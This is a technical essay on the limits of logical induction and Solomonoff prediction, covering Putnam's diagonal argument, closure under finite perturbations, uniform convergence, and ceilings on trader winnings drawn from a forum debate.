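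*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies logical induction to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops. No program can solve it in general. Yet if a quickly generated sequence contains only programs that halt, the price of "the nth program halts" on day n tends to a dollar. If all the programs in the sequence instead run forever, the price of "the nth program halts within g(n) steps" on day n tends to 0 for every computable function g, however fast it grows. The statement that a program halts is harder to refute when the number of steps has no limit. Some programs run forever although this can't be proved from the axioms, and the statement that such a program halts keeps a positive price in the limit.

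### Whether anyone can know when to trust a price

The critic called Alex in that discussion, who compared logical induction to a majority vote that nobody could run often enough, relies on an impossibility proof much like the one above. Suppose a program could calculate how long to run a logical inductor to learn the limiting price of any sentence to a given precision. We could then show, for each sentence, either that the limit is not 0 or that it is not 1. The sentences whose limit was shown not to be 0 would form a computable set that contains every provable sentence and no refutable one. No such set exists for arithmetic. Alex concludes that even in principle nobody can run logical induction long enough to get probabilities they can trust to be reasonably accurate.

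This proof assumes only that a method's probabilities tend to 1 for provable sentences and to 0 for refutable ones, and it doesn't use non-dogmatism. So no computable method whose beliefs about arithmetic become correct in this way can have a computable rate of convergence, and the objection is no reason to prefer a rival method with the same aim.

Alex's inference from the proof is less secure than the proof itself. The proof shows only that no single program works for all sentences. For one particular theorem and one tolerance, the last day on which the price is too low is a fixed number, and a trivial program can print it. The sequence of sentences about prg likewise has a definite N for each tolerance. Knowing that N exists doesn't reveal its value, but the proof doesn't rule out finding it for a particular sequence.

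No program can compute a general rate for patterns of sentences either. A sequence that repeats the same theorem every day is quick to generate, so provability induction applies to it, and its N is the day after which that theorem's price stays high. A program that could calculate N for every quickly generated sequence of theorems would therefore compute f, which is impossible. A restricted class of sentences may be easier. Running prg for long enough settles a statement about it on a particular input, so a computable rate for such statements would not lead to the contradiction in the proof, though Garrabrant and colleagues don't give one.

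Alex also judges a price by its distance from its limit, which isn't always the right standard. Ten cents is a sensible price for a contract that pays a dollar if an unknown digit of π is a 7, even though the limit is either zero or a dollar. Alex grants that the paper has subtler results of this kind but replies that they, too, hold only eventually, which is correct for the paper's theorems. Knowing that a price is reliable on a given day would require a bound for the pattern it belongs to. The impossibility proofs don't rule out finding such a bound for a pattern of practical interest.

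### A bad sequence for every computable predictor

An older impossibility result for sequence prediction comes from Putnam's 1963 argument against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a logic of inductive reasoning. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam requires a universal prediction method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. No method meets both conditions, because a program can run any computable method and always output a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2.

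For example, a familiar predictor treats the data as tosses of a coin and averages evenly over all possible biases. After n bits, of which k were ones, it gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). The construction writes whichever bit the predictor considers less likely, or a 0 in a tie. The probability of a 1 starts at one half, so the first bit is a 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the next bit is a 1. This returns the probability to one half, so the third bit is a 0. The probability is then 2/5, so the fourth bit is a 1. Continuing this way produces 010101…, an obvious pattern. Yet the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so it incurs at least one bit of log loss in every round. Adding strict alternation to its hypotheses would fix this fault, but the new predictor is still a program, so the construction produces another bad sequence for it.

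Solomonoff's M meets the first condition but not the second. It is computable only in a weaker sense, since a program can approximate M(x) from below with values that never fall. Sterkenburg shows that the predictions M(x1)/M(x) don't have even this property. If a program could approximate them from below, it could be used to build a computable sequence that M doesn't learn. The sequence starts with ones until the approximate probability of another 1 rises above one half. This must happen, because the sequence of all ones is computable and M learns every computable sequence. The approximation never overshoots, so the true probability is also above one half. The next bit is then a 0, followed by ones until the same thing happens again, then another 0, and so on. M gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often on this sequence, which contradicts the fact that it learns every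 computable sequence. Weaker kinds of computability don't help, because at each level a similar construction defeats the predictors of that level.

A program can still approach each of M's predictions through values that rise and fall, but Putnam's argument rules out a computable rate of convergence. Suppose a program could calculate, for every string x and tolerance ε, how many steps bring the approximation permanently within ε of the true prediction. Then a computable predictor could run the approximation in round t for long enough to come within 1/t of M's prediction. Its distance from M's predictions would shrink to zero, so it would learn every computable sequence, as M does. By Putnam's argument no such predictor exists, so no program can calculate the number of steps needed.

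Logical inductors are computable, and a version of Putnam's construction works against them too. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Computing that price settles whether χₙ is true. Yet by a theorem in Garrabrant and colleagues' 2017 paper, the price of χₙ on day n tends to 50 cents, so it does not approach the truth value. This is consistent with provability induction, which covers only sequences whose sentences are all provable or all refutable. Logical inductors remain computable because their timely guarantees cover less than Putnam's first condition requires. For strings of bits that the axioms do not constrain, a logical inductor's limiting price is at least a fixed fraction of M's probability, but the inductor only approaches that limiting price.

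### Approximations that never agree

Two standard criticisms of Solomonoff's theory are that M is uncomputable and that it depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders answer the first by saying that M has computable approximations, and the second by saying that the priors of different machines come to agree as data accumulate. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these answers undermine each other, because computable approximations don't always come to agree.

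For example, let A be any computable approximation to M, and let d be the sequence that Putnam's construction produces from A. Let B be a predictor that gives half of its initial weight to A and half to a program that prints d. B is also computable. On d, A never gives the next bit a probability above one half. After ten bits, A has given the string so far a probability of at most 2^(−10), so nearly all of B's weight is on the program for d, and B gives the next bit a probability above 0.999. More data only make B more confident, so the two never agree. Two universal priors can't disagree in this way on a computable sequence, because each dominates every computable source, whereas A doesn't dominate the source of d.

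Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for some universal machine and some finite limits on the calculation. This answers the objection that B is an artificial predictor and not a real approximation to M. According to Neth, defenders of Solomonoff induction must therefore either keep universal convergence and accept that the theory is essentially uncomputable, or rely on computable approximations, which lack universal convergence and bring back the problem of an arbitrary and subjective starting point.

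Sterkenburg restates the dilemma and accepts its premise. People have a partial reply if they can agree on a list of computable sources that a program can enumerate. Suppose each of them predicts with a weighted mixture of the whole list. A general theorem about Bayesian mixtures, which Sterkenburg also presents, implies that if the data come from a source on the list, their predictions converge with probability 1 to that source's predictions, and so to each other. The weights don't matter, as long as none is zero. Priors that limit the running time of programs can provide such a list. But people still have to choose the list, and d is an example of what can happen with a source that is missing from it. This reply keeps convergence but gives up universality, so Neth's argument still applies to anyone who claims both for a computable method.

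Another reply is to treat M as an ideal to aim for. Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg compares this to philosophical work on norms of rationality that no actual person could satisfy but that people might approach. He finds that M gives little guidance as such an ideal. The theory doesn't settle which universal machine to use or show which of two approximations will predict better in the near future. Every computable approximation also lacks the universal reliability that was the reason for choosing M as the standard. In Sterkenburg's view, the ideal offers hardly more than the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

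Anyone who approximates M also needs a rule for when to stop calculating. If a computer can follow the rule, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats (see the opening section). If no computer can follow it, Sterkenburg argues that it is misleading to say M is within effective reach, because using M would require decisions that no computer could reproduce. A computable rate would solve the problem by showing when an approximation is close enough, but no such rate exists for M's predictions.

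## Guarantees that survive any finite beginning

No program can calculate, for sentences in general, how long to wait before a logical inductor's price is reliable. A stronger form of this objection is that a market can meet the logical induction criterion whatever prices it posts up to day N, however large N is. Every real run ends by some day N, so someone who knows only that a market is a logical inductor knows nothing about its prices in any real run.

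Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor can begin in any way. The conclusion follows because every real run ends.

### A million days of nonsense

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations. In their example, setting the price of every sentence, true or false, to 0 on the 23rd day ruins a logical inductor's beliefs on that day, but the market is still a logical inductor.

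The same goes for a much longer lapse. If we replace a logical inductor's first million price lists with lists on which "1+1=2" is free and "1+1=3" costs a dollar, a trader can take two free shares of "1+1=2" on the first day, double its order every day, and end up with about 2^1,000,001 shares, each worth a dollar. Its profit in dollars has more than 300,000 digits but is finite. From day 1,000,001 the trader faces the original prices, which it cannot exploit, so by the definition of exploitation it does not exploit the altered market either.

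No trader can exploit the ruined market. Suppose a trader T did. Then a second trader, S, could copy T in the original market. S does nothing for the first million days, then places the orders T would place. If an order depends on a price from the first million days, S looks up the nonsense price in a stored table. After those days both markets have the same prices, so S and T make the same trades at the same cost. Their fortunes differ only by the outcome of T's early trades. These involve a finite number of shares, each worth between nothing and a dollar, so the difference can never exceed some fixed amount. T's profit is unbounded and its possible loss is bounded, so the same is true of S. S therefore exploits the original market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor.

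S is still efficient because its table, though large, never grows. (This assumes that only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on any one day, as in the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct. Their theorem isn't restricted to such markets.)

Any finite series of computable price lists is therefore the beginning of some logical inductor. Requiring the inductor to have a short program doesn't rule out bad beginnings, because a program that prices everything at 0 until day 10^100 and then uses the prices from Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is only slightly longer than the algorithm itself.

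Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the theorem to show that logical inductors break Cromwell's rule, which is to give probability 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically true or false. On some days, for example, a logical inductor may be wrongly certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four. It always corrects such errors eventually, whereas a Bayesian who gives a true hypothesis probability 0 can never recover. This is partly good news, because a logical inductor can recover from any finite series of blunders, but the theorem sets no limit on how long the series may be.

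### Reichenbach's straight rule

Philosophers met the same difficulty in an older defence of induction. According to Sterkenburg, Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show induction to be reliable in every possible world, but he hoped to show that it succeeds wherever success is attainable. His "straight rule" estimates the long-run frequency of an outcome by its frequency so far, so 600 heads in 1000 tosses give an estimate of 0.6. Because the estimates are the observed frequencies, they tend to the limiting frequency whenever there is one, and no rule can find a limit that doesn't exist.

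Countless other rules have the same guarantee. One adds 300/n to the observed frequency after n tosses, with the total capped at 1. After 600 heads in 1000 tosses, it gives 0.9 instead of 0.6. After a million tosses the added amount is 0.0003, and it keeps shrinking toward zero, so this rule finds the limit whenever the straight rule does. For any finite record and any number between 0 and 1, some rule of this kind gives that number as its present estimate. Reichenbach knew about these rivals and preferred the straight rule for its simplicity, but this preference does not come from the guarantee. Sterkenburg notes that the defence ultimately failed to convince.

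*Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2022) shows that some standards about the long run can constrain what to believe today. In one of Lin's problems, an inquirer examines ravens one by one to find out whether all ravens are black, on the assumption that a nonblack raven, if there is one, will turn up eventually. After each raven, the inquirer may answer yes, answer no or suspend judgement. One method is to answer yes until a nonblack raven appears and no from then on. A perverse method is to answer no for the first million black ravens, then switch to yes, and return to no if a nonblack raven appears. Both methods settle on the truth in every case.

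Lin also requires a method to be stable, meaning that it never abandons the true answer once it has given it. Suppose the first nonblack raven is the two-millionth. The perverse method starts with the true answer, that not all ravens are black, but drops it after a million black ravens and returns to it a million ravens later. So it isn't stable, while the ordinary method is. A condition on possible futures therefore rules out answering "no" after the first black raven. With further conditions, Lin uses stability to defend the inference that all ravens are black even when a nonblack one might exist and never be seen.

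Stability still allows some bad beginnings. A method that suspends judgement for the first million ravens and then behaves like the ordinary one is also stable, since it never gives up a true answer. The logical induction criterion is weaker still, because it is closed under finite perturbations and so no finite beginning can violate it.

### A machine that tosses coins first

In Solomonoff induction, the choice of universal machine can similarly change the probability of any particular finite sequence by any factor and the sequence's complexity by any amount, as Sterkenburg notes. Two universal priors can therefore also differ by any factor in the ratio of the probabilities they assign to two predictions.

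A machine can even spoil a long series of predictions whatever the data are. Let U be an ordinary universal machine, and let V be a machine that reads its input until it has read either a 0 or a million ones in a row. If the 0 comes first, V copies the rest of its input to its output. If it reads a million ones, it runs the rest of its input as a program for U. V is universal because it can run every program that U can. But when its input is a series of coin tosses, V just copies coin tosses to its output, except with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

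For the first 999,980 rounds, the prior based on V gives each possible next bit a probability within a millionth of one half, whatever the data. If the data are 010101… and the shortest program for them on U has 100 bits, the prior based on U gives the true bit a probability below one half in at most 100 rounds. On the same data, the predictions of the prior based on V don't come very close to those of the prior based on U until about round 1,000,120. Both are universal priors, and both converge on this sequence.

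Unlike the logical induction criterion, the mistake bound for Solomonoff induction depends on the length of the shortest program for the sequence on the machine used. On V, a program for 010101… needs a million ones in front, so its length is 1,000,100 bits, and the bound allows for about a million bad rounds. Ruining the early predictions therefore increases the bound. Someone who has settled on U, and knows that K is at most 100 on U, still has a guarantee for finite runs. The logical induction criterion contains no comparable number, so ruining the early predictions doesn't affect whether it is met.

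But the theorems hold for V as well, so they give no reason to choose U over V. For AIXI the choice matters even more, because an agent acts on its early predictions and may not be able to undo the results.

### Newton's method and a list of fractions

In 2017 someone called Rob criticized the logical induction paper in an essay on Tumblr. Tarn Fletcher started the discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* by linking to the essay on a forum for research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners and agents. Rob, commenting as IAFF User 240, called the definition of logical induction too weak because the criterion distinguishes only between bounded and unbounded profits and ignores how quickly a market corrects the prices that a trader profits from.

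Rob illustrates this with two ways of finding where a function equals zero. The function x² − 2, for example, is zero at the square root of 2. Newton's method repeatedly improves a guess by following the function's slope. Starting from 2, it gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.414216, and after four steps the error is less than two trillionths. The other method, which Rob says is "just trolling you", goes through all positive fractions in an arbitrary order and keeps the one whose square is closest to 2 so far. Some fraction lies within any given distance of the root, so the best guess also converges to it. But the first 10^100 fractions in the order might all be larger than 1000.

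Vadim, who had written a paper applying similar ideas to forecasting, answered that the comparison fails in two ways. It is trivial to prove that some method converges to the root, but hard to prove that any market meets the criterion. A list of fractions is also more contrived than the construction of a logical inductor, though Vadim conceded that this is a matter of opinion. The difficulty of the proof is a good reason to value the theorem as mathematics, but a market that meets the criterion can still produce nonsense for a million days. The naturalness of the construction is a reason to favour the particular market it produces, but not the criterion.

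Rob also describes a change that removes the paper's guarantees but makes no practical difference. Suppose someone alters the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues so that it stops adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3, which is a tower of powers, 3^(3^(3^…)), with more than seven trillion levels. Every price anyone will ever see stays the same. But the altered algorithm considers only finitely many traders, so the proof that it is a logical inductor no longer works, and the theorems that depend on that proof no longer apply.

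Vadim replied that the altered algorithm still resists every trader on its shortened list. For example, provability induction needs only one trader for each sequence of theorems and each tolerance, so it still holds within that tolerance for any sequence whose trader is on the list. Rob accepted this but pointed out that the original theorems cover infinitely many patterns, and the shortened list keeps only finitely many of them. Finding out which ones remain would mean going "back to the blackboard".

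The ruined market meets the criterion but is useless for a million days. The algorithm with the shortened list is no longer proven to meet the criterion, but it performs exactly as well as the original for longer than the universe will be habitable. A proof that a market is a logical inductor is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good prices in a real run.

### What the algorithm does beyond the criterion

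A huge class of markets satisfies the criterion, including all the ruined ones, but the algorithm is a single market with definite prices from the first day. The algorithm may therefore behave well at finite times in ways that the criterion doesn't require. Vadim gives Rob this answer and draws a comparison with Bayesian inference. Under certain conditions, Bayesians with different starting points come to agree in the limit. This is a weak property, but Bayesian inference also has stronger properties.

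Another commenter in the same discussion points out that the algorithm already has a stronger property, which the paper doesn't spell out. Each trader's earnings have a ceiling that depends on its initial wealth. This follows from the way the algorithm combines traders into a firm. Suppose the firm carries out one trader's orders at a thousandth of their size, and the budgets of all the others limit their combined losses within the firm to two dollars. The firm as a whole gains less than a dollar, so this trader contributes less than three dollars to it and would earn less than 3000 dollars at full size. If the trader buys only underpriced theorems, at a gain of at least a cent per share, it can never buy more than 300,000 shares in total.

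A sufficiently bad beginning would break this ceiling. The trader that doubled its order of free shares every day earned about 2^1,000,001 dollars, far more than 3000. So the ceiling is a property of the algorithm that many logical inductors lack. Like the mistake bound for Solomonoff induction, it limits the total damage but does not show when it will occur.

The order of the list determines how useful the ceiling is. If each trader has half the weight of the one before it, the thousandth trader's ceiling is around 10^301 dollars, which is too high to be a practical limit. The construction works with the traders in any order, and Rob objects that any result that holds for every order must also hold when nonsensical strategies fill the early places.

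Rob contrasts this with structural risk minimization, a statistical method that also has infinitely many classes of models but takes them in order of their capacity to fit arbitrary data. Vadim gives the example of fitting a polynomial of unknown degree. The method can determine a suitable degree from the data, and it works well because many real functions are smooth enough for a low-degree polynomial to approximate. The order is crucial when the sample is limited, although in the limit any order would work because the method would eventually reach the best class.

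Vadim suggested putting traders with short programs first, as Solomonoff did with hypotheses, on the grounds that simple patterns tend to matter more. Rob was interested and did not rule out that an algorithm with a good order would perform well, but thought its success would come from something "above and beyond satisfying the LI criterion". Rob also doubted that the criterion is the right minimum requirement, since a fast method might have to accept the failures that the criterion forbids. The shortened list is a small example of this, because it fails only on patterns whose traders nobody would ever reach.

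Lin (2024), in *Unified Inductive Logic*, proposes that an inquirer should look for the strongest guarantee the problem allows. For example, someone who tosses a coin to find out whether it is fair cannot be guaranteed the right answer, since a fair coin might land heads every time, but can still ask for a high probability of getting it right. By this standard, the logical induction criterion is at fault for setting no limit on profits, because the algorithm shows that a limit is achievable, but not for lacking a computable rate for all sentences, because no computable method with the same aim can have one.

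### Prices that never change

The criterion also excludes some prices that look excellent from the first day. Suppose a market posted a logical inductor's limiting prices every day. No program could calculate them, so this would not be a market in the formal sense, but it would price every provable sentence at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0. In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, the forum user Diffractor proved that some trader would exploit any market that posts the same probability distribution every day, including this one.

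The proof uses sentences about an infinite string of bits about which the axioms imply nothing. The first 20 bits can form 1,048,576 different sequences, and each sequence has a sentence describing it. Exactly one of these sentences is true, so their prices must add up to a dollar, or a trader could make a certain profit. At least one sentence must therefore cost no more than about a millionth of a dollar.

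Now let a trader go through all sentences about beginnings of the string, one per day. Each day it sells the shares it holds and spends a dollar on shares of the next sentence. The prices never change, so it always has exactly one dollar to spend and never risks more than that. On the day it buys the sentence that costs a millionth of a dollar, it holds about a million shares, which would be worth about a million dollars if the sentence were true. Sentences about longer beginnings are even cheaper, so these possible values have no upper limit. No theorem ever rules them out, so the trader exploits the market by the definition.

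Diffractor took this as a sign that the criterion is too strong, and called it "a restriction on the dance of the traders as they approach the limit". One proposed remedy is to ignore profits that a trader makes only in a set of worlds with probability zero. Another is to require that the value of the trader's holdings tend to infinity, which rules out holdings that reach ever higher peaks but keep falling back to a dollar. A commenter argued that a trader could still exploit constant prices under the second remedy. The trader could look for ever longer conjunctions of sentences, the nth costing at most 2^(−n) dollars a share, and spend 2^(−n) dollars on the nth. It would get at least one share of each for at most a dollar in total, and if all the sentences were true, its holdings would grow without bound.

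Later unpublished work, with most of the proof by Sam Eisenstat, weakens the criterion differently, by requiring that a trader actually make the money. Constant prices can then be acceptable for one particular deductive process. For example, if the process will list the theorems of arithmetic, a suitable list of constant prices treats them all as certain from the first day. Because this is foreknowledge rather than learning, the proposed repair is to require a method to succeed with every deductive process. Constant prices fail this test because one process may list a sentence and another its negation, and no fixed price is right for both. For methods that pass, the weaker criterion reportedly coincides with the original one.

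The repair does not help with the problem of finite runs. A method that succeeds with every deductive process can be altered to price every sentence at 0 for the first million days, whatever theorems it receives. For any given process, the altered method's prices differ from the original's on at most a million days, so they still form a logical inductor by closure under finite perturbations. The altered method therefore also succeeds with every process. To exclude it, a criterion would have to include some quantity that a bad beginning changes, such as the ceiling on each trader's profit.

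## One pattern at a time or all at once

Even when nobody has tampered with a logical inductor's early prices, its guarantees cover patterns one at a time. Provability induction, for example, guarantees that in any quickly generated sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n is close to a dollar once n is large enough. How large n must be depends on the sequence, and there are infinitely many sequences, so someone who consults the market on a particular day can't tell from this guarantee how many of them it has learned by then.

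### Pointwise and uniform convergence

Suppose a market has to learn patterns 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it is completely wrong about pattern k before day k² and exactly right from then on. It learns every pattern eventually, but on any given day it is still wrong about infinitely many of them. On day 1,000,000, for example, it is right about only the first thousand.

This is pointwise convergence, in which each property in a collection eventually holds, but from its own starting time. Convergence is uniform if a single starting time works for every property. For example, if the market's error about pattern k on day n were 1/(n + k), the error would be below 0.001 for every pattern from day 1000 on.

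The difference arises only for infinite collections of patterns. If a logical inductor gets each of 50 patterns right from some day onward, it gets all 50 right from the latest of those days onward. The same is true of any finite list, though it may be that nobody knows which day that is.

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues can't converge uniformly over all quickly generated sequences of theorems. On any one day it gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences, so on day 5000 some theorem has price 0. Take the sequence that repeats "1+1=2" forever, except that its 5000th member is this theorem. A program can generate the sequence quickly because it only has to store one exception. Provability induction therefore guarantees that the prices along the sequence converge to 1, yet the price on day 5000 is 0. The same construction gives a sequence that fails on any other day. Pointwise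 convergence still holds because each of these sequences fails only on the one day chosen for it.

### Traders who have not arrived yet

Rob, the critic who posted as IAFF User 240, traced the lack of uniformity to how such algorithms combine traders. The firm in *Logical Induction* adds one trader each day, so by day n only finitely many traders have had any influence on the prices.

Rob pairs each trader with a property we would like the market to have, roughly that it has closed, to within some tolerance, the price gap from which that trader profits. The aim is to conclude that particular properties hold on day n. But the trader for any one of them may not have joined the firm by then, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If a member can exploit a market, so can the firm, but the firm may take far longer. Rob concludes that "this framework just isn't built for uniform convergence".

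This is a stronger argument against the criterion than against the algorithm. Someone who knows only that a market is a logical inductor can't tell when the thousandth trader begins to affect its prices, or whether the market was built from a list of traders at all. In the algorithm, trader k joins on day k, so anyone who has the list can look up when a given trader joins.

The method also doesn't require gamblers to be added late. Vanessa Kosoy, who took part in the discussion under the name Vadim, had combined gamblers in much the same way in her forecasting paper, and Rob criticized her construction too. She answered that her sum was finite in each round only because she wanted a more general theorem. The gamblers she used make bets of limited size, so she could have included all of them from the start. That removes the wait but not the whole difficulty, because the weights in an infinite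 sum have to shrink. A trader with a weight of 2^(−1000) is in the sum on the first day but has practically no effect on prices until it trades on an enormous scale.

### One trader for many patterns

The commenter who pointed out that the algorithm caps each trader's earnings agreed with Rob that the criterion works pattern by pattern. But he or she thought this was fairly good and as much as anyone could ask. A single efficient trader can check many patterns at once. The number of sentences it can place orders on in day n grows polynomially with n, so it can check whether related prices are consistent, try several ways of finding proofs and test many statistical regularities, all on the same day.

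Suppose one efficient program can write down the nth sentence of the kth sequence for any k and n, and all these sentences are theorems. On day n, a trader checks the prices of the nth sentences of the first n sequences. If the cheapest costs less than 90 cents, the trader buys a share and holds it until the proof appears, like the trader behind provability induction. By the same reasoning, it stops buying from some day N on. On each day n from then on, the nth sentence of each of the first n sequences costs at least 90 cents. The kth sequence is therefore reliable from day N or day k, whichever is later, so the only unknown is N, rather than a separate starting day for each of infinitely many sequences.

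I think this would answer a good part of Rob's complaint if every pattern belonged to such a family, but they don't.

The sequences built from free theorems, for instance, do not form such a family. To write down the exception for day n, a program would have to find a theorem that is free on that day. If an efficient program could always do this, the market would violate provability induction. N also remains unknown, and it depends on the family and the tolerance.

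### Facts built into a trader

A uniform guarantee might require that, for every ε > 0, there is a day after which no trader can multiply its wealth by more than 1 + ε. The commenter explained that no logical inductor can meet this requirement, because a trader may have hard-to-compute facts built into it.

Take three consecutive digits of π, so far out that the market can't calculate them in time. There are 1000 possibilities, and a market with no reason to prefer any of them charges about a tenth of a cent for each. For each possibility there is a trader whose program simply contains those three digits and spends a dollar on them. One of these traders turns its dollar into about a thousand. With six digits, one of a million such traders would make about a million dollars. The winner needs no insight and hardly any computing time, and there are always digits further out. (The commenter also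 offered to construct a suitable sentence by self-reference, which would avoid any assumption about π.)

Some trader can therefore make a large profit after any day, however good the market is. The commenter objected to Rob's essay counting traders as mistakes for this reason, since a trader can profit whenever the market's prices don't already reflect everything the deductive process will list, and no computable market's prices do. Kosoy made a related point about learning in general. If two models first differ very late, nothing can tell them apart before then. For example, a sequence of zeros that switches to ones at position 10^100 is identical to all zeros until that position. Bayesian inference is also slow when the correct hypothesis has a low prior probability, and people take longer to notice a complex pattern than a simple one.

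Rob drew the opposite lesson. *Logical Induction* introduced the efficient trader and this notion of exploitation, so a critic may question these definitions as well as the results. If the definitions allow only a guarantee that is too weak, and rule out the most obvious stronger one, they may describe the problem at the wrong level of detail. The example of the digits of π counts against part of this reply. Any framework that compares a computable reasoner with every efficient strategy will include strategies that are right by luck, so this difficulty isn't specific to markets. It is a reason to compare the reasoner with fewer strategies, or to ask for a different kind of bound.

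### A ceiling on winnings

The commenter suggested asking instead for a simple function that bounds the factor by which each trader can ever multiply its wealth. The algorithm's ceiling on each trader's earnings provides such a function, which can be calculated using the lemmas of Garrabrant and colleagues.

The logical induction algorithm's list of traders pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs a trader's program for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, the trader makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list.

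For each trader k and each whole number b, the firm includes a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars. The algorithm scales down any order that could take the copy's losses beyond b in some world consistent with the theorems listed so far. If the original's losses always stay below b, the copy trades exactly as the original does from day k on. The firm multiplies the size of each copy's orders by 2^(−(k+b)).

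Let G be the copy's net winnings, so that it contributes 2^(−(k+b)) · G to the firm. Every other copy, with place k′ and budget b′, can cost the firm at most b′ · 2^(−(k′+b′)) dollars. Over all places the factors 2^(−k′) add up to 1, and over all budgets the terms b′ · 2^(−b′) add up to ½ + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. The other copies therefore lose the firm at most two dollars between them. Since the firm as a whole gains less than a dollar, 2^(−(k+b)) · G − 2 is less than 1, and

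G < 3 · 2^(k+b).

Garrabrant and colleagues give no numerical examples, but the ceiling on a trader's winnings is easy to calculate. A trader that risks one dollar needs a budget of b = 2, because its losses must stay strictly below the budget. If it is 20th in the list, its ceiling is 3 · 2^22, or about 12.6 million dollars. At a gain of ten cents per bet, it can win at most about 126 million bets. For the 200th trader, the ceiling is about 1.9 · 10^61 dollars, or 1.9 · 10^62 bets. A trader that had won a bet every second since the Big Bang would have won about 4 · 10^17 bets.

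Reinvestment makes these limits far tighter. Suppose a trader starts with a dollar and puts all its money into each bargain. A theorem bought for less than 90 cents pays a dollar, so each bet multiplies the trader's wealth by at least 10/9. After 155 such bets it has close to 12.6 million dollars, and a 156th would take it over the ceiling. The 200th trader can win at most 1339 such bets, and the 1000th about 6600. The last figure is close to 6578, the maximum number of rounds in which Solomonoff's M can give the true bit a probability of 0.9 or less when a 1000-bit program produces the data. In both cases a rival starts with a weight of about 2^(−1000), and each mistake by the market or by M multiplies the rival's wealth relative to the whole.

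The construction also works with weights that don't halve at each place. If trader k had the weight 1/(k(k+1)) instead of 2^(−k), the weights would still add up to 1 and the ceiling would be 3 · 2^b · k(k+1). The following figures compare the two choices for b = 2.

| Place in the list | Weight | Ceiling in dollars | Bets won at 10 cents each | Bets won with reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2^(−20) | 12.6 million | 126 million | 155 |
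| 200 | 2^(−200) | 1.9 · 10^61 | 1.9 · 10^62 | 1339 |
| 20 | 1/420 | 5040 | 50,400 | 80 |
| 200 | 1/40,200 | 482,400 | 4.8 million | 124 |

These bounds hold on every day of a run, not only in the limit, but they depend on the trader's place in the list, which is arbitrary. The proofs would still work if the trader in 20th place were moved to place 10^100. With the gentler weights, it could then win only about 4400 bets with reinvestment, but it wouldn't join the firm until day 10^100. Adding more traders each day would bring that date forward but require more computation per day.

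### Won bets and mispriced days

The number of days with bad prices can exceed the limit on won bets, because a trader may have to wait a long time for each bet to pay. Suppose the proof of the nth sentence always arrives ten days after day n. The reinvesting trader in 20th place misses at most nine further bargains while it waits for each proof. After it joins, the market can therefore underprice the day's sentence by more than ten cents on at most 1550 days. For this pattern, the limit on won bets gives a mistake bound that might be useful in practice.

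If the proof of the nth sentence instead arrives on day 2n, the trader bets on days 20, 40, 80 and so on, and after a million days it has won 15 bets. The ceiling allows 155, and even if the market underpriced every day's sentence, the trader wouldn't reach that number until about day 9 · 10^47. If the proof arrives on day 2ⁿ, as in the example of prg, the trader can't make its third bet until day 2^1,048,576.

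The trader could avoid idle days by dividing its money among many open bets, but each dollar would still be tied up until a proof arrived, so the trader's wealth would grow about as slowly as before. Slower proofs make the ceiling a weaker limit on bad prices, yet a market that prices statements well before they are proved would be most useful when proofs are slow.

### Kosoy's inequality

Kosoy gave Rob a similar bound for forecasting, where gamblers bet on a sequence of observations and a forecaster sets the odds. Gambler k has weight ξ(k), and a share ζ(c) of that weight goes to a copy with a budget of c. The weights ξ add up to 1, and so do the shares ζ. If gambler k's worst possible loss has stayed below b up to some round, then its best possible gain up to that round is at most

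Σ c · ζ(c) / (ξ(k) · Z),

where the sum runs over all budgets c, and Z is the total share of the budgets larger than b.

The numerator is the average budget, which is also the most that all the gamblers together can lose. The denominator is the combined weight of the copies of gambler k whose budgets are too large to restrict them. These copies all make the same bets, so we can add their weights, whereas the derivation for the logical inductor used only one copy. With weights of 2^(−k) and 2^(−c), Kosoy's limit is 2 · 2^(k+b), or about 8.4 million dollars for k = 20 and b = 2. If we also add the copies' weights in the logical inductor, its ceiling halves to about 6.3 million dollars.

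Kosoy described the inequality as something like a bound on the number of mistakes rather than on the time to convergence. Mistake bounds are standard in online learning, the study of methods that predict and learn one round at a time. A gambler far down the list has a small ξ(k) and can win many bets before the forecaster catches up.

### What the order contributes

Kosoy compared this dependence on the list with structural risk minimization to show that such dependence is normal. Structural risk minimization is a statistical method that chooses among classes of models, each containing the one before. A larger class can fit the data better but is more likely to fit accidents of the sample. The method balances better fit against this risk, and its guarantee is weaker if no good model appears until a late class.

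Rob said that this method, unlike the logical inductor, comes with a good order. Kosoy replied that any order will do. One can list the hypotheses arbitrarily and let the nth class consist of the first n. The classes are nested, so their capacity to fit arbitrary data can't decrease as n grows, and the theorems apply. On this view, the order comes from outside the method and expresses where one expects to find a good hypothesis.

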